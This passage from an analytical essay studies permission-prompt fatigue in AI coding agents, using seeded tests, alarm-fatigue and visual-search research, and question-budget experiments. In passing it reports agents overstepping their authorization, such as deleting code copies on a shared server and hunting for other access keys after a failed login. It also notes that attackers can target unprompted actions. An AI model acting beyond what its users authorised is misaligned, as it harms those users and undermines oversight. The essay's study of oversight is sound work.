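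It is not yet clear whether any of this makes patients safer. Ferreira and colleagues found that studies rarely measured patient outcomes, and none was a large randomised trial across several hospitals. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) examined 13 publications and concluded that the benefits varied and might not last. Fewer alarms make a ward quieter, but a hospital could also reduce the number of alarms by switching off ones it needs.

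### What agent designers can copy

The first practice to copy is counting how many prompts are actionable. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites the international standard, under which an alarm is actionable if staff would be expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. By a comparable test, a permission prompt is actionable if a careful user would refuse the action, change it or look into it further. Developers can't determine this from users' answers if users approve by habit. Drew and colleagues had experts judge a set of alarms independently of what the nurses did, and an agent's developer could do the same with a sample of prompts.

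Developers who count an agent's prompts should break the count down by source. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes staff who tallied alarms for ten hours before changing anything. They traced 75% of the audible alarms to one type of monitor, and most of that monitor's alarms concerned blood oxygen. Developers might likewise find that a few rules produce most of the prompts.

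Rules that produce only useless prompts can then be removed, though some may just need repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that told doctors to verify a patient's medications and appeared whenever they opened the form before the pharmacist had finished with it. The way to fix that alert is to change when it appears, rather than train doctors to read it more carefully.

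Someone also has to be responsible for the total number of alerts. Ancker and colleagues counted 126 different reminders in use over the study. Each may have seemed worthwhile to whoever proposed it, but each addition may make people less likely to accept reminders that others proposed. In the Swedish emergency departments, nearly everyone interviewed thought the whole team was responsible for alarms, and one doctor said that people may not react because they assume the problem is somebody else's. The Joint Commission recommends that a team of clinicians, engineers, IT staff and risk managers review alarm settings and incidents. For an agent, one person or team could approve every new rule that adds prompts and check how the total number of prompts has changed.

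The comparison between alarms and permission prompts has limits. A nurse who silences an alarm doesn't authorize anything or change the patient's condition, but a user who approves a prompt without reading it causes the action to happen. Ignoring an alarm leaves a patient in danger, while ignoring a prompt normally just leaves the agent waiting, unless the software treats silence as consent. In the Shanghai hospital, a prescription sent to a pharmacist for review went through if nobody answered within 30 seconds, and about a fifth of these reviews timed out.

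Delaying also works less well for prompts than for alarms, because a brief dip in blood oxygen often corrects itself, while a proposed command will be just as risky 15 seconds later. Removing a prompt is a bigger step than removing an alarm, because the agent must then either take the action without approval or skip it. An attacker can also learn which actions an agent takes without asking and aim for those, whereas a patient's heart doesn't adapt to the hospital's alarm settings.

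## Testing whether people review what they approve

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests.

The refusal rate is little more informative. Suppose users refuse 30 prompts in every 1,000, and one of the 1,000 is harmful. At least 29 of the refused actions are then harmless, and users may have refused them because they wanted to do the job another way. The refusal rate is 3% whether or not users refused the harmful one.

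A seeded test measures the catch rate directly. The tester places a known harmful request among ordinary ones and records whether the user refuses it. The app-store experiment worked this way, but the students in it had a list of permissions to refuse, which an agent's users don't have.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

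The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

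If these testers had checked everything the automatic reviewer allowed, they would have caught six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to catch the commands it missed.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it would explain only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them early on.

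With this many testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so chance isn't a serious concern. The setting is a bigger concern. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have felt safe, as in the laboratory studies of browser warnings. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful.

Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refuses everything catches every dangerous command, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without the rate of wrong refusals. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, a catch rate of 13.6% would mean that at least some of them were reading the commands. If they refused 13%, the same catch rate would mean that they could hardly tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

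Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier evaluation in which the automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Those cases were probably harder to catch than the commands in the seeded test, because an agent that oversteps is usually doing something connected to its task. The article also acknowledges that people who carefully check every action may be worse off with the automatic reviewer. The seeded test doesn't contradict this, because it compared the reviewer with typical users, not careful ones.

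Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the result to justify a new default. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but noted that the automatic reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

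Some evidence from real projects is consistent with the seeded test. In May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. However, flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and people may choose manual approval for their riskier work.

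### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

People did much better in a public browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026) analysed over 40,000 plays containing 409,000 decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66.3% of them, nearly five times the catch rate in Anthropic's study.

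The game also recorded when players blocked safe commands. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some players who caught every threat had blocked every command. At the other extreme, 7% of players approved every command. A typical play had about ten commands, so catching every threat meant catching only three or four.

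Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35% of commands that accessed things outside the task, like stored passwords. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It runs a script stored in the project, which in the game also sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed the script's contents. Players missed the three threats hidden behind script names like this 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run malicious code.

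Players also blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. They seem to have judged many commands by how alarming they looked. A seeded test that uses only alarming-looking commands will therefore make people seem better at reviewing than they are.

Miss rates fell over the first few commands of a game and rose again towards the end. Wauters saw this as a possible sign of fatigue, but noted that players may have rushed as time ran out.

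### Why people miss rare threats

Threats were common in the game, and players knew they had to look for them. In Anthropic's study, each tester saw only one dangerous command and was not told to look for one. Both differences probably lowered the testers' catch rate.

People searching images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

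Experts can also miss what they rarely see. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 known cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a breast-screening clinic over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the seeded cancers. Nine months after the clinic test ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

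The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues argued that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The same doubt applies to the gap between Anthropic's study and the game, because the two differed both in rarity and in whether people knew about the test.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target, although they can still tell targets from other items about as well as when targets are common. They may also stop searching sooner.

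Demanding more evidence can be reasonable. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *W* the cost of a wrong refusal and *L* the loss from a missed threat. A reviewer who wants to keep average losses low should refuse when the signs in the prompt are more than

((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*W* ÷ *L*)

times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. If both mistakes cost the same, that threshold is about 2 in the game and 999 when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. An odd-looking command can therefore be worth refusing in the game and worth approving at work. If a missed threat costs 100 times as much as a wrong refusal, the threshold at work falls to about 10.

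Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. A reviewer whose mind has wandered isn't weighing the evidence, so telling them to be more suspicious may not help for long.

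Extreme rarity can cause far more misses than Wolfe and colleagues found. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game about checking luggage. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

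| Setting | How common the targets were | Did people know to look for them? | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding study (Anthropic) | One per session | No | 13.6% |
| Permission game (Wauters) | About 34% of commands | Yes | 66.3% |
| Mammograms in the clinic (Evans and colleagues) | About 1% of cases | Yes | 70% |
| The same mammograms in the laboratory | 50% of cases | Yes | 88% |
| Airport Scanner, rarest items (Association for Psychological Science) | Each under 0.15% | Yes | 27% |
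| Airport Scanner, commoner items | Each over 1% | Yes | 92% |

The tasks differ too much for exact comparison, but the rarity of dangerous commands alone probably doesn't explain the 13.6%. For a tester who saw the dangerous command after 50 harmless prompts, about 2% of prompts had been dangerous. When targets were about that rare, the radiologists and the Airport Scanner players still caught most of them. But the radiologists and players only had to search, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done. Most agent users are also trying to get other work done, and harmful prompts are probably even rarer for them.

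### Signs of fatigue in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. For the reasons above, the 97% alone doesn't show whether users review the prompts. The higher rejection rate for plans is more informative because it shows that users will object when the agent asks about something they care about. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users often reject one just to request changes, so the gap doesn't measure how carefully people read prompts.

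Users have also been getting rid of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. It's unclear whether those are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly all the rule-writers let the agent run almost anything without asking. If they are shares of those with rules, about half do. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

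These choices distort the approval rate. Saved rules remove some prompts from the count, and users who turn off prompts altogether drop out of it. Those users may be the ones who were approving everything. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still see.

People describe their reviewing more favorably in surveys. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

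A company can't assume that its most thorough code reviewers will also catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

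Knowing about the risks was not associated with closer review either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review.

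### Stepping in instead of approving

People who approve actions without reading them, or turn prompts off, may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

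Anthropic concluded that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder was more reserved about the same figures in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, where a heading says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They intervene in four more turns in every hundred, and the increase may have other causes. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder tasks, and Claude Code starts new users on manual approval, so some of the change could reflect its default settings.

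Most of these interventions have little to do with danger. Users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32% of cases), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People who watch an agent can steer it well and still be too slow to stop a deletion that takes a second.

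### How to run a seeded test

A company can run a seeded test to find out whether its users review prompts. The seeds should resemble harm that its agents might cause, and past incidents are a good source. At Anthropic, an agent told to "clean up old branches" tried to delete copies of the code on a shared server, and another responded to a failed login by searching for other access keys, which could have been meant for a different task. Some seeds should look routine, like `npm run analyze`, and some should go beyond the task without looking dangerous. The test should pair each harmful seed with a harmless one that looks about as alarming, such as a command that clears a build folder, to measure how often users wrongly refuse.

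Before using the seeds, the company should show them to a few experts who didn't write them, giving them plenty of time but only the information a user would see. If the experts can't agree about a seed, the company should drop it. The game's players split almost evenly over a command that displays a user's shell settings, which is dangerous only for people who keep passwords or access keys there. The share of seeds the experts catch is also a realistic upper limit on what other users can be expected to catch.

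Seeds must be rare enough not to change what users expect. Evans and colleagues showed each radiologist about eight seeded cases in nine months, and nobody reported noticing one. For someone who sees 20 prompts a day, one harmful seed a month is about one prompt in 400. The matching harmless seed can appear on another day. Seeds should appear at random times, both early and late in long sessions.

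The result is more precise with more seeds. For a catch rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 harmful seeds and five with 400. If 100 users each received one a month, it would take four months to reach 400. Repeated answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the true margin is somewhat wider, and it is better to test more people than to test a few people more often. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 15% to 25% under a new prompt design, a company would need about 250 people in each group, with one seed each.

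A seeded test gives only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. Someone who catches six of 12 seeds in a year could have a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. That range is too wide for a performance review, and people who fear punishment may start refusing every request.

To keep the test harmless, the software should never run the seeded command, whatever the user answers. It should also discard any "don't ask again" rule the user creates in response, since that rule could let the agent run the same command later without asking. After the test, the software should show the user the agent's original request, which still needs an answer. The seeded command should name files and web addresses that don't exist, in case someone copies it and runs it by hand.

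Users should agree to the test beforehand without knowing when the seeds will come. If someone refuses a seed, the software should immediately reveal that it was a test so that they don't investigate a fake attack. The radiologists learned that a case was part of the study only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. People who approve a seed can be told after the test ends, because telling them immediately would make them more alert and distort later measurements.

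A company may want that extra alertness. Airports project images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and tell screeners immediately when they catch one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on students searching for rare letters. Extra trials with known targets and immediate feedback helped the students find more of the other targets, without more false alarms. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the ones in the extra trials. It seemed to arise because the students came to expect more targets, not because of the feedback.

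This kind of training may not carry over well to agent prompts, where the next harmful command may look nothing like the last. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) also warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases detected no more cancers than having two people read each scan.

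A company that reports a catch rate should publish several other numbers with it.

| Number to report | Why the catch rate needs it |
|---|---|
| Catch rate for each type of seed, with its margin of error | A high rate for alarming commands can hide a low rate for routine-looking ones |
| Wrong refusals of harmless partners | Someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate |
| Catch rate by number of earlier prompts in the session | An average can hide a decline |
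| Approval rate and time taken to answer | A change in either can prompt a new test, though neither shows whether people judged correctly |
| Share of risky actions that produce a prompt | Users can't refuse what they never see |

The last number can change the result considerably. If a quarter of sessions run with prompts off and harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, a catch rate of 13.6% means users stop only about 10% of harmful actions. For sessions without prompts, the company can place the seed in the agent's running log instead and record whether and how quickly the user stops the agent.

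## Measuring what an interruption costs

A seeded test measures how much protection prompts provide, but not whether that protection justifies the interruptions. With each interruption, the user spends time reading the request, deciding, and getting back into what they were doing. The interruption can also add stress, and it leaves the agent idle until the user answers.

The earlier calculation of when a prompt is worth reading counted only the reading time. That is correct for a user who already has the prompt in front of them, because they have been interrupted whether or not they read the command. Whoever decides whether the agent should ask also has to count the time the user needs to get back to work. In the earlier example, 20 seconds of reading was worthwhile if a harmful action would waste more than about three and a half hours of the user's time. Suppose that getting back to work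 takes another two minutes. Showing the prompt is then worthwhile only if a harmful action would waste more than 140 ÷ (0.002 × 0.8) = 87,500 seconds, or about 24 hours. The result depends heavily on how long people take to get back to work, and the best-known figure for that measures something else.

### The 23-minute figure

Gloria Mark, who studies office work at the University of California, Irvine, described one of her studies in an interview with Gallup. Her team followed 36 managers, analysts, developers and other staff for three days and timed everything they did. People resumed 82% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and worked on about two other tasks in between. According to a *Forbes* summary of her research that the university passed on, it takes over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus" after an interruption, but the study's average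 is the time people took to return to the interrupted work.

The figure therefore measures how long people stayed away from a task, not how long they took to concentrate once they returned. *No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), a closely related field study of 24 workers, supports this reading. It found an average gap of 25 minutes and 26 seconds, with 2.26 other pieces of work in between. The workers typically spent about 11 minutes on a piece of work before switching, so by a rough estimate the other work could take about 25 minutes, nearly the whole gap.

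The gaps also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55 minutes, so a few very long absences probably raised the average. In about half the interruptions, people broke off on their own. The study left out interruptions about the work at hand, which the workers said were helpful, so it is weak evidence about prompts from an agent that the user is already watching. Users can also answer a ten-second prompt without moving on to two other tasks.

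### Faster work under more stress

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) describes a laboratory test of the effect of interruptions, in which 48 people, mostly German students, played a human resources manager answering email. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails, one of them without interruptions. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes, either with questions about personnel or with unrelated ones, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

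| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

With interruptions, people spent about a tenth less time on the emails and made no more errors, but they reported more stress, frustration and effort. The times exclude the interruptions themselves, so people didn't necessarily finish sooner. Mark and colleagues think people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. Each interruption may still have caused a delay, hidden by faster work between interruptions. Each set of emails took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment didn't test whether people could keep up this pace all day.

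A company that measures only its developers' output could therefore conclude that prompts do no harm. People who work faster to make up for interruptions may also read the next prompt less carefully, although the experiment didn't test that. Questions related to the current task were about as stressful as unrelated ones, despite what the office workers had said about them. A related prompt may therefore seem more reasonable without being less stressful.

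### Returning to code, or waiting for it

Programming may be harder to resume than email, because programmers have to remember how the parts of a program fit together and what they meant to do next. Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, counting a new session after any break of at least 15 minutes. Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that included editing, and took more than 30 minutes in about 30%.

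These delays include more than recovery time. The recordings don't show why anyone stopped, and a programmer who hasn't edited anything for half an hour may be hunting for a bug. Laboratory studies, which usually time the first action after someone is told to resume, find delays of seconds. The 2026 paper *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites recovery times between these extremes, at 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for work on security or a program's overall design.

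Those figures describe people doing the work themselves. Someone who has handed the work to an agent may have less to remember, but may also have less to do. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily at a large technology company. Ten often watched the agent, which tended to feel like a waste of time. Eleven switched to other work and could get absorbed in it for longer than they intended. They couldn't plan around the wait, because a run might end "within five seconds, or like an hour".

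The researchers then watched 16 people use agents to build small web applications or make videos. Without any help during the waits, which lasted a median of 76 seconds, participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. A side chat about the task reduced the share of time in other tabs to 13%, but participants reported a higher mental workload.

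How hard it is to return to work after a prompt depends on what the user was doing when it appeared. A user who is watching the agent has almost nothing to return to, but one who is reviewing a colleague's code must leave that work, recall what the agent was doing, decide whether to approve the request, and then find their place in the review. How often an agent should ask therefore depends partly on when it asks.

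Supervision takes effort even without switching. Most of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. Such reports are a poor substitute for timing people. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer.

### The agent's idle time

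*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) categorizes the ways people can control an agent, and approval during a run is the only category that pauses the agent to wait for a person. Clarifying questions can also pause an agent. The personal agent described in *SemaClaw* (2026) stops work for both approval requests and clarifying questions until the user responds.

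Many organisations can tolerate a short pause. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that the most common limit on how long a deployed agent could take was on the order of minutes, and 17% of deployments had no defined limit. Only five of the 20 systems it examined in detail had to respond in real time. For the other 15, a wait of a few minutes matters little, since the alternative could be days of human work.

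If an agent asks for permission just after its user has gone home, a decision that takes ten seconds can hold up the work until morning. The time between a prompt's appearance and its answer is therefore a good measure of the agent's idle time but not of the user's effort. To separate the two, a company would also need to record when the user first looked at the prompt.

### A price for each question

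Time doesn't capture the whole burden, because a pointless question can be more tiresome than a useful one that takes just as long to answer. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, devised a price that takes this into account. It applies to messages in which an agent chooses to ask the user for something. Most are clarifying questions, and the others are suggestions and optional confirmations. Each message costs

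1 + (1 − *r* ÷ 20) + (1 − *v* ÷ 10) units.

Here *r* is a score from 0 to 20 for how easy the message is to understand and answer, and *v* is a score from 0 to 10 for how worthwhile the question is. A language model assigns both scores without seeing the user's reply. A question gets a high *v* only if it asks for something that the task requires, that the user can supply, and that the agent can't find in the conversation or with its tools.

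A conversation's attention cost is the sum of the units its messages add. A perfect question adds 1 unit, and one that is both unreadable and pointless adds 3. A question with a readability score of 16 and a value score of 8 adds 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. If a shop's agent asks a customer with only one order to confirm which order they mean, the question might be just as readable but score 1 for value, so it would add 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 units. The units are for comparing agents and don't correspond to minutes.

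Two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations without seeing their costs, to test whether the costs matched human judgement. In 60 pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions, so a question count couldn't distinguish them. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The value score accounted for nearly all of this agreement and alone matched their judgements 74% of the time. Readability alone matched them 57% of the time, which could be chance, though the paired conversations differed little in readability.

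The test supports penalizing avoidable questions more heavily, but it was small. The 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 85%, and the researchers had chosen pairs whose penalties clearly differed. The annotators were also reading other people's conversations rather than having an agent interrupt their own work.

### What a limit on questions saves

Zhang and colleagues used this measure to test interruption budgets, which cap how many questions an agent may ask during a task. Eight models handled 382 customer-service tasks involving retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the customer, who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Once an agent reached its cap, the software refused further questions and told it to continue with the information it had.

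With no cap, the agents sent an average of 2.84 such messages per task and scored 49.4 out of 100 for completing the tasks. When they could not ask anything, they scored 35.4, so asking raised their score by 14 points.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Average score | Share of total score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
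| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |

With a budget of one question, agents kept 86% of the total score but lost half of the points that asking had added. The share of the total score makes small budgets look better than they are because it includes the 35.4 points that agents earned without asking anything.

The budget counted messages, so an agent could put several questions into one. Agents did this in 64% of messages under the tightest cap, up from 53%. But the number of separate questions fell by 68%, so bundling explains little of the drop in messages.

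The best limit on questions also depends on the task. In online shopping, where one message could ask about several preferences, limiting the agent to one question preserved 93% of the gain from asking. In the other three areas, the same limit preserved between 20% and 35%. On a separate set of research tasks, where the simulated user typically revealed one clue per question, limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16% on average and lowered the score by 3.1 points.

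### The break-even price of attention

Whether a question budget is worth the lost reward depends on how much the user values their attention. Compared with letting the agent ask freely, a budget of three questions reduced the average attention used from 4.42 units to 2.84, a saving of 1.58, and lowered the score by 2.8 points. The break-even value of a unit of attention is therefore 2.8 ÷ 1.58, or about 1.8 points. The budget is worthwhile only for users who would give up more than that to save a unit.

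A company could convert this into time by deciding how many lost seconds are as bad as one unit. If it chooses 30 seconds, the budget saves the equivalent of 47 seconds per task. That saving outweighs the lost 2.8 points if a perfectly completed task is worth less than about 28 minutes of the user's time. The budget is probably sensible for a quick purchase but may not be for rebooking a family's flights.

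Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the models to ask sparingly and concisely. This cut the attention cost by 16% and lowered the score by 2.4 points. The budget of three questions lowered the score slightly more but cut the attention cost by 36%. The instruction left each model to judge which questions it needed, and nothing stopped a model that judged badly. Averaged over the four areas, the attention cost fell by about 30% for GPT-6-Astra, which already asked well, and by 16% for GPT-4.1, which asked far more, but rose slightly for Llama-4-Maverick. As with Yue's inbox agent, an instruction was not reliable, and only a limit enforced by the software was.

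A cap controls the number of questions but not their quality. When the agent checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, attention cost fell by a further 13% at the same budget, with little loss of reward. But attention cost can also be low because an agent fails to ask questions it should. In online shopping, even agents with no cap learned only 31% of customers' unstated requirements.

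Some models gained much more from each question than others. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Across all four areas, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than seven points per unit of attention, and no other model gained more than 3.3.

Models that ask better questions should have larger question budgets because their second and third questions are more likely to be worth the user's attention. When three points were deducted for each unit of attention, GPT-6-Astra did best with three questions, Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with two, and the other five models with one. Giving each model its own budget raised the average score after deductions by only 0.9 points over the best single budget. A company that uses one model for one kind of work can find the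 right cap by testing a few options, but these results don't justify an elaborate system for setting it.

### Why permission prompts remain unpriced

The customers in these experiments were simulated, so they never became tired, impatient or careless. The results also depend on the instructions given to the simulated customer. In a smaller test with different instructions, unlimited asking used 47% less attention for GPT-6-Astra and 24% less for GPT-4.1. Budgets still saved attention, but a company couldn't assume its own users would produce the same figures.

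The budgets also exempted any message that the company's rules required, such as checking a customer's identity or confirming a change before making it. With no cap, agents sent 3.4 exempt messages per task and 2.84 that counted. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-6-Astra averaged 1.6 questions and nearly 12 exempt messages. When Zhang and colleagues counted each exempt message as one unit, the savings fell from 73% to 38% for a budget of one question, from 52% to 27% for two, and from 36% to 17% for three.

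An enforced permission prompt is more like these mandatory confirmations than like a clarifying question, so the experiments didn't set a penalty for it. Adding a flat one-unit penalty for each prompt wouldn't be enough, because the task score measures whether the agent did what the customer wanted, not how much harm refusing permission could prevent. The formula also applies the same penalty to the fortieth request as to an identical first one, so it ignores fatigue.

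## Deciding which actions should reach the user

To decide whether an action is worth interrupting the user for, an agent's developer needs to know how likely the action is to be unwanted, how much damage it would do, and how likely the user is to stop it if asked. Researchers worked out most of this calculation for programs that ask users what they want.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. If *g* is the probability that the user wants the help, the expected utility of acting is

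*g* × (utility of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *g*) × (utility of acting when they don't).

The expected utilities of asking and of doing nothing have the same form, and the program should choose the option with the highest value. Suppose that acting and doing nothing are each worth 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and that asking is always worth 0.8 because it settles the matter but bothers the user. LookOut should then do nothing when *g* is below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%. These thresholds change with the stakes. If the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so the program should be surer before opening one.

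*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that LookOut made no allowance for a user who doesn't answer in time. Its estimate of the drawbacks of asking therefore left out the delay.

Horvitz's method needs someone to supply the utility of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model calculate it for each possible question. The model lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility. Call this set of probabilities *b*, and let *V*(*b*) be the expected utility of the best action the agent could take on that basis. The model then imagines each answer *y* to a question *q*, revises its probabilities to *b*<sub>*y*</sub>, and works out how well it could do afterwards. The value of the question is

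VoI(*q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y*) × *V*(*b*<sub>*y*</sub>) − *V*(*b*),

and the agent asks only if this exceeds the cost of the question.

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that its user wants a morning flight, and that booking the right flight is worth 60 minutes more than booking the wrong one. Acting now is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 minutes on average, and acting after a truthful answer is worth 60, so asking is worth 18 minutes. If the agent were 99.5% sure, asking would be worth 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, so a question that takes half a minute to answer would waste the user's time.

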